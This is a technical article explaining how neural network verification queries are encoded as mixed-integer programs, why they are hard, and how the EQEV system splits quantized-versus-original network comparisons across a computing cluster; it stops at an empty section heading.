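# Neural network verification with partitioned mixed-integer programming on computing clusters

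## What is a neural network verification problem, and why is it hard?

Neural network verification proves mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a specified set. Testing cannot do this, because each test covers one input and the set is usually infinite. Interest in verification comes from uses where a rare error could do serious harm. For example, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined 45 prototype networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid a collision. It proved, among other properties, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

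For many networks, one can write the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints over variables, some of which must take integer values. Mature solvers give exact answers to such programs, but solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and one machine soon isn't enough. One can instead split the program into pieces and solve them on the hundreds of CPUs in a computing cluster. How much this helps depends on how the solver handles a query and on the query's answer.

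### The query and its possible answers

A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property that the network's output must satisfy for every allowed input. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write this as the claim that ψ(f(x)) holds for all x in X, where f is the function the network computes, X is the allowed set and ψ is the property. Verification tools work on the negation by searching for a counterexample, which is an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false.

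The most widely studied property is local robustness. A classifier for handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, for example, receives 784 pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns ten scores, one per digit. For an image of a 5 that the network classifies correctly, local robustness means that the score for 5 stays the highest when each pixel changes by at most ε = 0.1. A counterexample is an image within those limits on which another digit's score exceeds the score for 5. These conditions are all linear inequalities, two for each pixel and one for a comparison such as "the score for 3 exceeds the score for 5".

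In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) ran this query on every test image for one such classifier. They found a counterexample for 4.38% of the images and proved that the classifier was robust on all the others. A strong gradient-based attack on the same network had found counterexamples for only 4.11%, so it had missed them for a few images.

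A tool can return one of three answers. SAT (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists, so the property fails. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that none exists, so the property holds. Unknown means that the tool reached no conclusion, which happens with the exact methods discussed here when time runs out.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) calls methods that are both "exact". Many faster methods give up completeness. They compute a region that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce, but usually also contains many it cannot. If the whole region satisfies the property, so does the network. If part of the region violates it, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the violating outputs.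 This imprecision can be large. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the largest pixel change for which incomplete methods could certify robustness was less than half the smallest change that fools the network. A complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some queries open, but a longer limit lets it settle more of them.

### One ReLU neuron as linear constraints

Most of a network is linear, since each neuron first computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer. The difficulty comes from the activation function applied to that sum, x. This is usually the ReLU, y = max(0, x), which leaves a positive x unchanged (the neuron is active) and replaces a negative x with 0 (the neuron is inactive). Because its graph has a kink at zero, no set of linear constraints on x and y alone describes it exactly.

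A binary variable solves this. Suppose that x certainly lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with l below zero and u above. Let a be 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. A maximum is never smaller than either of the things it compares, so y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x hold in both states. What is missing is a ceiling on y, which should be x in the active state and 0 in the inactive one. Two further constraints supply it, and the encoding that Tjeng and colleagues use is then:

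- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

When a = 1, the last line becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x forces y = x. The third line becomes y ≤ u and excludes nothing. When a = 0, the third line becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 forces y = 0. The last line becomes y ≤ x − l, which y = 0 always satisfies because x − l is never negative. The four constraints therefore allow exactly the points on the ReLU's graph.

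If l = −2 and u = 3, the two ceilings are y ≤ 3a and y ≤ x + 2(1 − a). At x = 0, both choices of a give y = 0. But a MILP solver starts with a relaxation in which a can be any number between 0 and 1, because that makes the problem an ordinary linear program, which it can solve quickly. At x = 0, the ceilings are then 3a and 2 − 2a. The first rises with a and the second falls, and they meet at a = 0.4, where both equal 1.2. The relaxed neuron can therefore output anything up to 1.2 when the real neuron would output 0.

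In general, the relaxation allows y up to u(x − l)/(u − l), the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). With the two lower constraints, this line encloses a triangle, here with corners at (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (3, 3). Tjeng and colleagues show that this triangle is the smallest convex region containing the graph, so no linear constraint on x and y alone can shrink it, though constraints that also involve the neurons feeding x sometimes can. The errors of separate neurons then combine, because a spurious output of 1.2 in one layer enters the weighted sums of the next.

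The size of the triangle depends on the bounds. Older encodings used a single large constant M in place of both −l and u, which is why the method is usually called "big-M". This encoding is still exact while a is binary, but with M = 100 the relaxed neuron could output up to 50 at x = 0. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) warned of this weak relaxation in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* and computed bounds through the network to keep M small. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced separate l and u with one symmetric constant, the mean time to solve the final MILP for an MNIST image rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds. The encoding also needs finite bounds, and Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the translation into a MILP guarantees them only if the query bounds every input.

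### Branch and bound

The full program consists of the input constraints, a linear equation for each weighted sum, the four constraints for each ReLU, and the negated property. Any solution in which every a is 0 or 1 is a counterexample.

Solvers look for a counterexample by branch and bound. The solver first solves the relaxation, in which every a can take any value between 0 and 1. If the relaxation has no solution, there is no counterexample, because the relaxation includes everything the real network can do. If it has a solution in which every a is 0 or 1, the search ends with the answer SAT. Otherwise the solver picks a neuron whose a is fractional, creates two new problems, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1, and treats each in the same way. For the neuron above, a = 0 gives y = 0 and restricts x to zero or below, while a = 1 gives y = x and restricts x to zero or above. Each new problem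 therefore replaces the triangle with one of the two line segments of the true graph. Specialised verifiers work similarly even when they do not use a MILP solver. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes how *Reluplex*, which extends a linear programming algorithm to handle ReLUs directly, also creates two new problems, one for each state of a neuron.

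*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) traces such a search on a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1. The output plus 2.5 must never be negative. A relaxed check of the whole problem gives −2.1, which suggests a violation, but the input it proposes satisfies the requirement when run through the real network, so theation is a false alarm. Splitting on one ReLU gives two sub-problems, and both produce false alarms again. Splitting each of those gives four. Two pass with a margin of 0.4, a third produces another false alarm at −0.3, and the fourth, at −1.4, yields a genuine counterexample. The search then stops, with the third sub-problem still unresolved.

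If the property had been true, that third sub-problem would have needed further splitting, and this splitting is what makes verification slow. A network with n neurons that could each be in either state has up to 2^n combinations of states. Fixing every state leaves a linear program, which is easy to solve, but thirty such neurons can produce more than a billion of these programs. Katz and colleagues report that naively enumerating the cases comes close to this worst case in practice and works only for very small networks.

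Only unstable neurons, those whose bounds allow both states, count toward n. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active for every allowed input and the encoding needs only y = x. If u ≤ 0, it needs only y = 0. Neither case requires a binary variable. Whether a neuron meets either condition depends partly on how carefully its bounds are computed. The following example adapts one from Vorobyov and Ilyushin by adding a bias of 3. Let p and q lie between −1 and 1, let s = p + q and t = p − q, and let the neuron receive x = s + t + 3. Since s + t = 2p, x lies between 1 and 5, and the neuron is always active. Interval arithmetic, the method that takes the least computation, bounds s and t separately. Each lies between −2 and 2, so the resulting bounds on x are −1 and 7. With those bounds, the neuron appears unstable and receives a binary variable it does not need. A method that computes tighter bounds removes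 this variable, which could otherwise double the search.

Measurements by Tjeng and colleagues show that a network's total size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Two of their MNIST networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each, but were trained differently. One had an average of 121 possibly unstable neurons per query and took 3.5 seconds; the other had 546 and took 136 seconds, with about 3% of the images still undecided at the time limit. A third network was ten times larger, with 48,064 ReLUs, but had only 312 possibly unstable neurons and took 46 seconds. Unstable neurons don't fully explain these differences, because the number of labels that bounds alone could rule out also mattered. The figures also show that 2^n greatly overestimates the work needed. A solver that had to visit all 2^121 cases would never finish, but this one finished in seconds because the relaxation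 discarded nearly all of them at once.

### NP-completeness

Complexity theory nevertheless gives reason to expect that some queries will be too hard for any solver. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, and a fast general method for deciding whether one exists would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

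Katz and colleagues argued for this by a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of clauses can all be true at once, where a clause is true if at least one of its three true-or-false statements holds. A single ReLU can evaluate a clause. If q1, q2 and q3 are the values of the three statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)) is 1 if at least one statement is true and 0 if none is. If the network adds up the results for all n clauses, a verifier that determines whether the sum can reach n has to solve the 3-SAT problem.

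Sälzer and Lange found two gaps in the proof, though they did not doubt the result. The method for keeping the network's real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1 did not fully work, and no one had shown that whenever a counterexample exists, one is short enough to write down and check. They repaired both gaps. In their version, an algorithm guesses the state of each neuron and then solves a linear program for the rest. The problem stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and one output. It becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, which fits the role of unstable neurons in the search.

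Networks with few inputs may not be easier to verify. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for networks of two or more layers, deciding whether the output is positive anywhere is hard even when difficulty is measured by the number of inputs (technically, W[ℓ − 1]-hard for ℓ layers). Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve this problem in time that grows explosively only with the number of inputs and polynomially with the size of the network. These results describe the worst case, and the queries that people care about may well be easier.

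### Clusters, and why a proof waits for its slowest part

A cluster is a collection of separate computers, or machines, joined by a fast network. Each machine has several CPUs and its own memory. A process is a running program with its own memory. It can contain several threads, which run at the same time and read and write that memory. Processes on one machine can also set up a region of shared memory to exchange data with little overhead. Processes on different machines share no memory, so they must send messages, usually using the MPI (Message Passing Interface) standard. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Verification for δ-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization*, use all of these in EQEV, a system that checks whether a network converted to integer arithmetic stays close to its original. Their standard set-up has 21 machines with 16 CPUs each, 336 CPUs in total. One process,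 the coordinator, hands out work and records results, and the worker processes do the solving.

Some verification work is easy to spread over such a cluster. Tjeng and colleagues needed about ten hours on 8 CPUs to check a full MNIST test set, and since every image is a separate query, more CPUs would have shortened the wait. A single query that is too hard for one machine is more difficult to distribute. Cheng and colleagues ran the branch and bound of one MILP on several cores, and the speed-up was almost linear up to a certain number of cores. The alternative is to split the query beforehand into sub-problems, for instance by ranges of an input or by the states of chosen neurons, and to give each one to a worker as a separate query.

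The sub-problems must together cover every case of the original problem. A counterexample in any sub-problem is also a counterexample to the original, so once one worker finds SAT, the others can stop. The overall answer is UNSAT only if every sub-problem returns UNSAT. If any sub-problem times out and none is SAT, the overall answer is unknown.

Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, give an example with two workers. One way of splitting a query produces sub-problems that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another produces sub-problems that take 150 and 160 seconds, so the total work is the same. If the property holds, proving it takes 300 seconds with the first split and 160 with the second. But if the 10-second sub-problem contains a counterexample, the solver finds it within 10 seconds using the first split, despite the imbalance.

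With enough workers, a proof takes as long as its slowest sub-problem, and more CPUs help only if that sub-problem can be split into easier ones. Lopsided splits are common. Huang and colleagues describe a typical case in which a problem is divided into ten sub-problems, of which nine take a few seconds and the tenth is as hard as the original. Ten workers then finish barely sooner than one worker would on the original problem, and nine of them are idle for most of that time.

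The order in which workers solve the sub-problems matters mainly when the answer is SAT. Zhang and colleagues built a verifier that starts with the sub-problems most likely to contain a counterexample, and report speed-ups of up to 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The method did particularly well on queries where a counterexample existed. When a property holds, ordering the sub-problems saves little time because the verifier still has to refute all of them.

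## How is a quantized network compared exactly with the original?

The query that EQEV spreads over its 336 CPUs concerns two networks instead of one. Quantization replaces the real numbers in a trained network with small integers, usually of 8 bits, so that the network needs less memory and power. According to *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Tesla's self-driving chip runs 8-bit networks. The integers only approximate the original numbers, and the errors can build up from layer to layer. Developers usually measure the loss of accuracy on a test set, which guarantees nothing about other inputs. EQEV tries to prove that the outputs of the original and quantized networks stay close on every input in a region.

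### From real numbers to integers

A quantization scheme has two constants. The scale s is the size of one integer step, and the zero point z is the integer that represents the real number 0. The scheme turns a real number r into the integer

q = Round(r/s + z),

and s(q − z) converts q back into a real number.

Suppose that s = 0.02, z = 128, and q is an unsigned 8-bit integer, so it lies between 0 and 255. For r = 0.513, r/s + z is 153.65, which rounds to 154. Converting back gives 0.02 × (154 − 128) = 0.52, an error of 0.007. Rounding alone causes an error of at most s/2, here 0.01. Errors can be much larger for numbers outside the representable range, which runs from −2.56 to 2.54. For r = 3, r/s + z is 278, which is replaced by 255 and converts back to 2.54, an error of 0.46.

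A quantized layer computes with these integers directly. Huang and colleagues model the default scheme of PyTorch, a widely used deep learning framework, in which the inputs, weights and outputs of a layer each have their own scale and zero point. With integer inputs x_i, integer weights w_i and a quantized bias b, each neuron goes through four steps:

1. Compute the weighted sum v = z_y + (s_w·s_x/s_y) · Σ(w_i − z_w)(x_i − z_x) + b.
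2. Round v to the nearest integer.
3. Clip the result to the range from 0 to 255.
4. Take the maximum of the result and z_y.

The factor s_w·s_x/s_y converts the sum into steps of the output scale. The last operation is the quantized form of the ReLU, because z_y represents 0.

For example, a neuron might have inputs 0.513 and −0.3, weights 0.804 and 0.497, and no bias. With the input scale above, the inputs become 154 and 113. With s_w = 0.01 and z_w = 0, the weights become 80 and 50. The sum is 80 × 26 + 50 × (−15) = 1,330. If s_y = 0.05 and z_y = 10, the factor is 0.004, and v = 10 + 5.32 = 15.32. This rounds to 15, and neither the clip nor the maximum changes it. The quantized output therefore represents 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, while the original neuron outputs about 0.263. If the second input were −1 instead, v would be 8.32. The quantized neuron would round this to 8 and then raise it to 10,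 which represents 0. The original neuron would also output 0.

The scales, zero points and weights are fixed before the network runs, so only the x_i vary. The weighted sum is therefore linear in the variables, which makes a MILP possible.

### What counts as close enough

A quantized network can't be expected to reproduce the original outputs exactly, so the property includes a tolerance δ. Let N be the original network and N_Q the quantized one, with its outputs converted back into real numbers. The two are locally δ-equivalent around an input x* if, for every x that differs from x* by at most r in each component, every output of N_Q(x) differs from the same output of N(x) by less than δ. For an image with pixel values from 0 to 255, r = 4 means that each pixel can change by up to four grey levels. Global δ-equivalence is the same property with r large enough to include every possible input,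 which for these images is r = 255. Most of those inputs look like noise.

δ-equivalence limits the change in the scores, and the label can still change. If the original scores are 5.0 for one digit and 4.9 for another, a quantized network that stays within δ = 0.2 can reverse their order. The label is only safe where the winning score leads every other score by at least 2δ, since each score moves by less than δ. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, treat agreement on the label as a separate property, which they call Top-1 equivalence. They found that the techniques that speed up proofs about differences in scores do not help with it.

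### Both networks in one program

EQEV's MILP contains full copies of both the original and quantized networks. The two copies share the same input variables, one real variable per pixel, and constraints restrict these variables to the region around x*.

The original network receives these variables directly and needs the usual four constraints per ReLU. The quantized network first has to convert them into integers. A verifier for a single quantized network can skip this conversion and start from integer inputs, as *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* does, but here the real input has to be present because the original network needs it. For a pixel x, let v = x/s + z be the value before rounding. An integer variable q then stands for the rounded value, with two constraints:

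- v − q ≤ 0.5
- q − v ≤ 0.5 − ε

One of the inequalities should be strict, because otherwise a value of 7.5 could round to either 7 or 8. MILP solvers usually do not support strict inequalities, so the encoding uses a non-strict inequality with a small constant ε instead.

Every quantized layer then needs the weighted sum, a similar pair of inequalities for the rounding, and an encoding of the clip. A clip to the range from 0 to 255 is a maximum followed by a minimum: first m = max(q, 0), then min(m, 255). The big-M method can express both. For m = max(p, k), with a binary variable a and a large constant M, the constraints amount to:

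- m ≥ p and m ≥ k
- m ≤ p + M(1 − a)
- m ≤ k + M·a

As in the ReLU encoding, the binary variable selects the case, so a = 1 forces m = p and a = 0 forces m = k. The minimum works the same way with the signs reversed. The final maximum with z_y doesn't need a separate encoding, because raising the lower limit of the clip from 0 to z_y has the same effect. In the example above, clipping to the range from 10 to 255 replaces steps 3 and 4. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* describes this merger, which PyTorch also performs to save computation. The paper also describes a similar merger that absorbs batch normalization (a rescaling of a layer's values) into the weights.

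Finally, the program converts each integer output q into a real number, s_y(q − z_y), and subtracts the matching output of the original network. The negated property requires the largest absolute difference to be at least δ, so any solution is a counterexample to δ-equivalence. Since |d| = max(d, −d), the same encoding of a maximum also covers the largest absolute difference, although EQEV then splits the condition into its separate alternatives.

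This program is at least twice as large as one for either network alone. Huang and colleagues tested EQEV on a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and ten outputs. The original network adds 200 ReLUs to the program. The quantized copy adds 784 integer variables for the pixels, 210 for the rounded sums and up to two binary choices for each of the 210 clips, before bounds eliminate any of those choices. Doubling the number of binary choices squares the number of combinations in the worst case.

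Fixing the state of every ReLU no longer leaves a linear program, because an active neuron in the quantized network must still output a whole number. With a clip to the range from 10 to 255, there are 246 candidates. If the solver drops this requirement, the output can lie anywhere within half a step of v, which is an error of up to 0.025 when s_y = 0.05. Each neuron can have a different error, and the next layer computes a weighted sum of them. If the combined errors cannot bring the difference up to δ, the solver can settle the query with the relaxation alone. Otherwise it has to branch on the integers, for instance into q ≤ 15 and q ≥ 16. Huang and colleagues point out that the problem remains NP-hard even with every ReLU fixed.

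### Bounding the difference before solving

EQEV tries a faster method before it calls the MILP solver. It adds a layer with weights of 1 and −1 to join the two networks into one, whose outputs are the differences between each quantized output and the corresponding original output. It then computes lower and upper bounds on each difference with Marabou, a verification tool for neural networks. Marabou's standard analysis handles weighted sums and ReLUs, and *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* extends it to rounding and clipping. Rounding moves each bound by at most 0.5. Clipping a value q to the range from 0 to 255 can be written with two ReLUs, as 255 − ReLU(255 − ReLU(q)).

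There are three possible outcomes. Suppose that δ = 2:

- If the bounds of every output lie strictly between −2 and 2, the networks are δ-equivalent.
- If any output has a lower bound of at least 2 or an upper bound of at most −2, the property is false.
- In all other cases, for instance when one difference lies between −1.4 and 2.6, the analysis is inconclusive.

A verdict of "false" is hard to reach this way because it requires the two networks to differ by at least δ on every input in the region, even though a single such input would be a counterexample.

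Even inconclusive bounds remove some binary variables and narrow the ranges of the remaining variables. EQEV also uses these bounds later to decide where to split. In the main experiments by Huang and colleagues, which used values of δ close to the largest real difference between the networks, interval analysis alone settled no query.

One reason for loose bounds is that two networks with almost identical weights rise and fall together, and an analysis that bounds each one separately loses this connection. If the original output lies between 3 and 8 and the quantized output is always exactly 0.1 higher, separate bounds put the difference anywhere between −4.9 and 5.1. Paulsen and colleagues developed a remedy in *ReluDiff* (2020), which tracks the difference itself through the layers. For one connection with original weight w and input x, and new weight w′ and input x′, the change in the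 product is

w′x′ − wx = w′(x′ − x) + (w′ − w)x.

Both terms on the right are small when the networks are similar. The difference x′ − x has already been computed for the previous layer, and w′ − w is a known constant. After each weighted sum, another rule bounds how the ReLUs change the difference. *NeuroDiff* (2020) tightened this approximation with convex bounds. Both methods are sound but incomplete. They can handle a network with quantized weights, but not one that also rounds the values passed between layers.

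*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) closed this gap. A ReLU neuron can be always active, always inactive or unstable, so comparing a pair of neurons from two ordinary networks involves nine combinations. A quantized neuron clips its value at two limits, which gives six possible patterns. Pairing these with the three ReLU states gives 18 combinations, and QEBVerif needs rules for all of them. It also allows for an error of up to half a quantization step each time a value is rounded.

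A toy network in their paper shows how much the method tightens the bounds. Analyzing the two networks separately puts one hidden neuron's value between 0.36 and 0.92 in the original and between 0.25 and 1 in the quantized version. Subtracting these ranges puts the difference between −0.67 and 0.64. Tracking the difference directly narrows this to between −0.194 and 0.133, about a quarter of the width, and most of what remains is the rounding allowance of 0.125 on either side. Rounding the activations also matters. On a smaller input region, the same network's largest error is 0.044 when only the weights are quantized and 0.067 when the activations are too.

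If the bounds do not prove the property, QEBVerif encodes both networks as a MILP. It adds the difference bounds for the hidden neurons as extra constraints, which the QEBVerif paper reports are very helpful on hard queries. EQEV adopted the idea of encoding both networks in an exact program, but the two tools solve different problems.

| | QEBVerif | EQEV |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization scheme | Scale is a power of two, zero point is 0 | PyTorch's scheme, with arbitrary scales and zero points |
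| Inputs considered | Integer inputs only | All real inputs in the region |
| Outputs compared | Score of the predicted class | All scores |
| Interval analysis | Tracks the difference layer by layer | Standard analysis of the joined networks |

EQEV's query is more demanding in the first three rows. For images, restricting inputs to integers loses little, since stored pixels are normally whole numbers, and EQEV may return a counterexample with fractional pixels that no ordinary image file contains. In the last row, EQEV uses the weaker method. Teuber and colleagues report that researchers long thought it inefficient to analyse joined networks with general tools, because errors accumulate in both copies. Later work disputed this, but in Teuber and colleagues' experiments, tools that track differences still did better when the two networks had similar weights. A quantized network and its original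 have similar weights, so EQEV may be sending harder programs to its cluster than it needs to.

The encoding of the quantized half comes from *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, which shares several authors with the EQEV paper. It was the first to model PyTorch's quantization scheme precisely, and it checked the robustness of single quantized networks more than twice as large as earlier methods could handle. Its program uses only integer variables because its authors found such programs easier to solve than mixed ones. EQEV lost this advantage when it added the original network, and the change also undermines part of the argument that the encoding is exact.

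### Inputs that the encoding leaves out

Huang and colleagues describe their MILP as sound and complete. Strictly speaking, the two rounding inequalities do not quite achieve this.

In the hidden layers, the inequalities require q to lie between v − 0.5 + ε and v + 0.5. This window has a width of 1 − ε, so for some values of v it contains no integer. With ε = 0.01 and v = 7.495, for example, q would have to lie between 7.005 and 7.995. The real network rounds this v to 7, but the program has no solution for it and therefore excludes every input that leads to it. The same happens whenever v is less than ε below a half-way point between two integers.

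For a network with integer inputs, a small enough ε avoids the problem. The sum of integer products is always an integer, so v can only change in fixed steps. In the earlier example, the step is 0.004, so an ε of 0.004 or less excludes no possible value of v. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* makes this argument, which still applies to the hidden layers of EQEV.

It does not cover EQEV's first step, where the value before rounding comes from a real-valued pixel and can take any value. Every half-way point has a gap next to it, however small ε is, and the query excludes any image with a pixel in a gap. Huang and colleagues require only that ε be small. If all 784 pixel values were spread evenly, ε = 0.0001 would exclude about 7.5% of the region and ε = 0.000001 about 0.08%.

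A false proof is much less likely than these percentages suggest. In the input layer, the gap is a strip of width ε just above each half-way point. Values from 7.5 to 8.5 round to 8, for example, and only those between 7.5 and 7.5 + ε are missing. Moving a pixel out of this strip doesn't change the quantized network's output and barely changes the original's. Any counterexample in the strip therefore has a neighbour outside it with almost the same difference between the two outputs, so the program can miss a violation only if that difference exceeds δ by a tiny amount. The exception is a region whose upper edge falls inside the strip, because the program then excludes the integer 8 for that pixel, and the output for 8 could be noticeably different.

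Exact ties are also rounded inconsistently. In the hidden layers, ε is in the inequality that limits how far v can exceed q, so 2.5 rounds up to 3. In the input layer, ε is in the other inequality, so 2.5 rounds down to 2. PyTorch follows neither rule. Its documentation for *torch.round* specifies "round half to even", which rounds 2.5 to 2 but 3.5 to 4. A note on a PyTorch code change, *Fix rounding error flakiness in quantized_test*, confirms the same rule for quantization.

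The formula Round(r/s + z) differs slightly from PyTorch's code. According to the documentation of *torch.fake_quantize_per_tensor_affine*, a function that imitates quantization, the software rounds r/s first and then adds z. If r/s = 2.5 and z = 3, this gives 2 + 3 = 5, while adding first and rounding 5.5 to the nearest even integer gives 6. The PyTorch note *Make the CUDA fake quantize logic consistent with CPU fake quantize logic* labels the version that rounds last "legacy". The order matters only when r/s is halfway between two integers and z is odd.

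Rounding ties in the input pixels matter as little as the gaps do, because a slightly different pixel value avoids them. In a hidden layer, a small change to the input may not avoid the tie. In the earlier example, an integer sum of 125 gives v = 10.5, which EQEV's constraints round to 11 and PyTorch's rule rounds to 10. This affects every input that produces the same integers, and the error enters the next layer as a full step. Such ties should be rare with arbitrary scales, but they occur regularly when the scales are powers of two.

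Writing "≤ 0.5" in both inequalities fixes both problems. No input is then left out, and at a tie the program allows both integers, so it includes the real network's behaviour whichever way that network rounds. This can occasionally produce a false counterexample at a tie, which is easy to detect by running both networks on it.

### Solver tolerances and deployed code

MILP solvers compute with floating-point numbers and accept solutions that violate constraints by a small tolerance. If ε is smaller than this tolerance, the solver cannot reliably distinguish the two sides of a rounding boundary. Large constants make the error worse. If M is 1,000,000 and the solver accepts a = 0.000001 as 0, the term M·a contributes 1 instead of 0, and the output of a clip can be wrong by a full integer step. Tight bounds allow a smaller M, which is another reason to compute them first.

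Errors of this kind that produce a false SAT do little harm, because anyone can run both networks on the proposed input and measure the difference. An UNSAT result can't be checked this way. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) warn in *No Soundness in the Real World* that solvers may use heuristics that break soundness, and cite earlier work that exploited numerical errors in a MILP solver to make a verifier return wrong results.

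Their main argument would apply even to a perfect solver. Verifiers reason about a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, where the result can depend on the precision and the order of operations. In single precision, for example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 instead of 1. A proof about the ideal network may therefore not hold for the program that runs on a device.

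Quantization avoids part of this problem. Integer sums are exact in any order as long as they do not overflow, and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to get guarantees that hold in practice. But in EQEV's comparison, the original network, the conversion of the inputs and the scaling of each sum normally use floating point. The resulting rounding errors are tiny compared with tolerances such as δ = 2, unless one pushes a value across a rounding boundary and changes an integer. The PyTorch note on rounding errors describes such a case. On ARM processors the code divides by the scale, while the general version multiplies by the reciprocal, and this difference made tests fail intermittently.

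EQEV's result is therefore exact for a mathematical model of the two networks, apart from the gaps and ties. In practice, a proof with a margin, such as δ = 1.9 when the application can tolerate 2, is more useful than one exactly at the limit.

### Is a quantized network harder to verify in theory?

For several years, the literature suggested that quantization makes verification harder. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) that a version of the verification problem for quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe that it includes problems harder than any in NP. The three concluded that quantization adds difficulty because verifying ordinary ReLU networks is NP-complete.

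Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, dispute this reading. The earlier proof used properties written in bit-vector logic, which can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs. When the property consists of linear constraints, as in most verification work, verifying a quantized network is NP-complete, as it is for ordinary networks. The problem is in NP because one can guess an input, run the network and check the result. It is NP-hard because the standard reduction from 3-SAT needs only the numbers 0, 1 and ½, which practically every number format can represent exactly.

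The theorems of Alsmann and colleagues show that richer properties are not enough to cause the jump to PSPACE, although they attribute it to those properties. With bit-vector properties, the problem is still NP-complete if the network is already quantized. It becomes harder when the query consists of an unquantized network and a separate description of the number format, with the bit width written as an ordinary number. A width of one million takes only seven digits to write, but a counterexample may then need a million bits for every input, too many to count as a short certificate. In this setting, the problem is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers with a fixed exponent width. The exact complexity for general floating-point formats is still open.

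None of these results covers EQEV's comparison of a quantized network with a real-valued one. For two real-valued ReLU networks, Teuber and colleagues report that finding a violation of this kind of equivalence is NP-complete. EQEV's mixed version is also in NP, because it is a MILP of moderate size and MILP feasibility is in NP. The second network and the rounding therefore don't put the problem in a harder complexity class, but they can still make it take many times longer to solve. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* cites evidence that binarized networks, the extreme case with one bit per number, have been harder to verify in practice than real-valued ones.

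## How can a problem be split by inputs or by neuron states?

To spread a query over a cluster, EQEV builds on Split-and-Conquer, a 2020 algorithm by Wu and colleagues. Split-and-Conquer splits a query into sub-problems, gives each one a time limit, and splits those that run out of time into smaller ones. Wu and colleagues designed it for single ReLU networks without quantization and built it into Marabou, the tool that EQEV uses for its interval analysis.

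In Split-and-Conquer, each worker ran Reluplex rather than a MILP solver. Reluplex first ignores the ReLUs and finds values that satisfy the linear constraints. If these values violate a ReLU, it tries to repair them, and it splits the neuron into its two states only after a set number of repairs (20 in the original version). This is meant to leave many neurons unsplit. Split-and-Conquer only needs a solver that returns SAT, UNSAT or a time-out, so a MILP solver can replace Reluplex, as it does in EQEV.

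### A queue with growing time budgets

The algorithm has four parameters: the number of initial sub-problems N0, the initial time budget T0, the number of pieces per later split N, and the budget factor F. It works as follows:

1. Split the query into N0 sub-problems and put them in a queue, each with a budget of T0 seconds.
2. Whenever a worker is free, give it the next sub-problem and run the solver until it finishes or the budget runs out.
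3. If the solver returns SAT, stop all workers and return SAT.
4. If it returns UNSAT, discard the sub-problem.
5. If it times out, split the sub-problem into N pieces and add them to the queue, each with F times the previous budget.
6. When the queue is empty and no worker is busy, return UNSAT.

Wu and colleagues set N0 to the number of CPUs, T0 to a tenth of a second per neuron (about 30 seconds for 300 neurons), N to 4 and F to 1.5. They chose these values by trying combinations on a small part of their benchmarks. A smaller T0 or F, or a larger N, makes the algorithm split more often. With an infinite T0, it splits only once, at the start.

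Splitting again can reduce the running time when the first split is uneven, as in the earlier example with sub-problems of 10 and 300 seconds. Suppose two workers start on this pair with T0 = 60. One finishes after 10 seconds and then has nothing to do. The other times out at 60 seconds, and the algorithm splits its sub-problem into four. If each piece takes 75 seconds, which is within the new budget of 90, the two workers finish after 210 seconds instead of 300. The total CPU time rises from 310 to 370 seconds because the first 60 seconds of work on the hard sub-problem are lost.

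The same budget would slow down the balanced split, whose sub-problems take 150 and 160 seconds. Both would time out at 60 seconds, and the workers would finish after about 215 seconds instead of 160, even if splitting the sub-problems further added no extra work. A short budget therefore protects against bad splits but delays good ones.

Further splitting helps only if the new sub-problems are faster to solve. Wu and colleagues observed that many possible splits produce at least one sub-problem that takes about as long as the original, or longer, so much of their paper deals with choosing where to split.

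### The model in Boolean satisfiability

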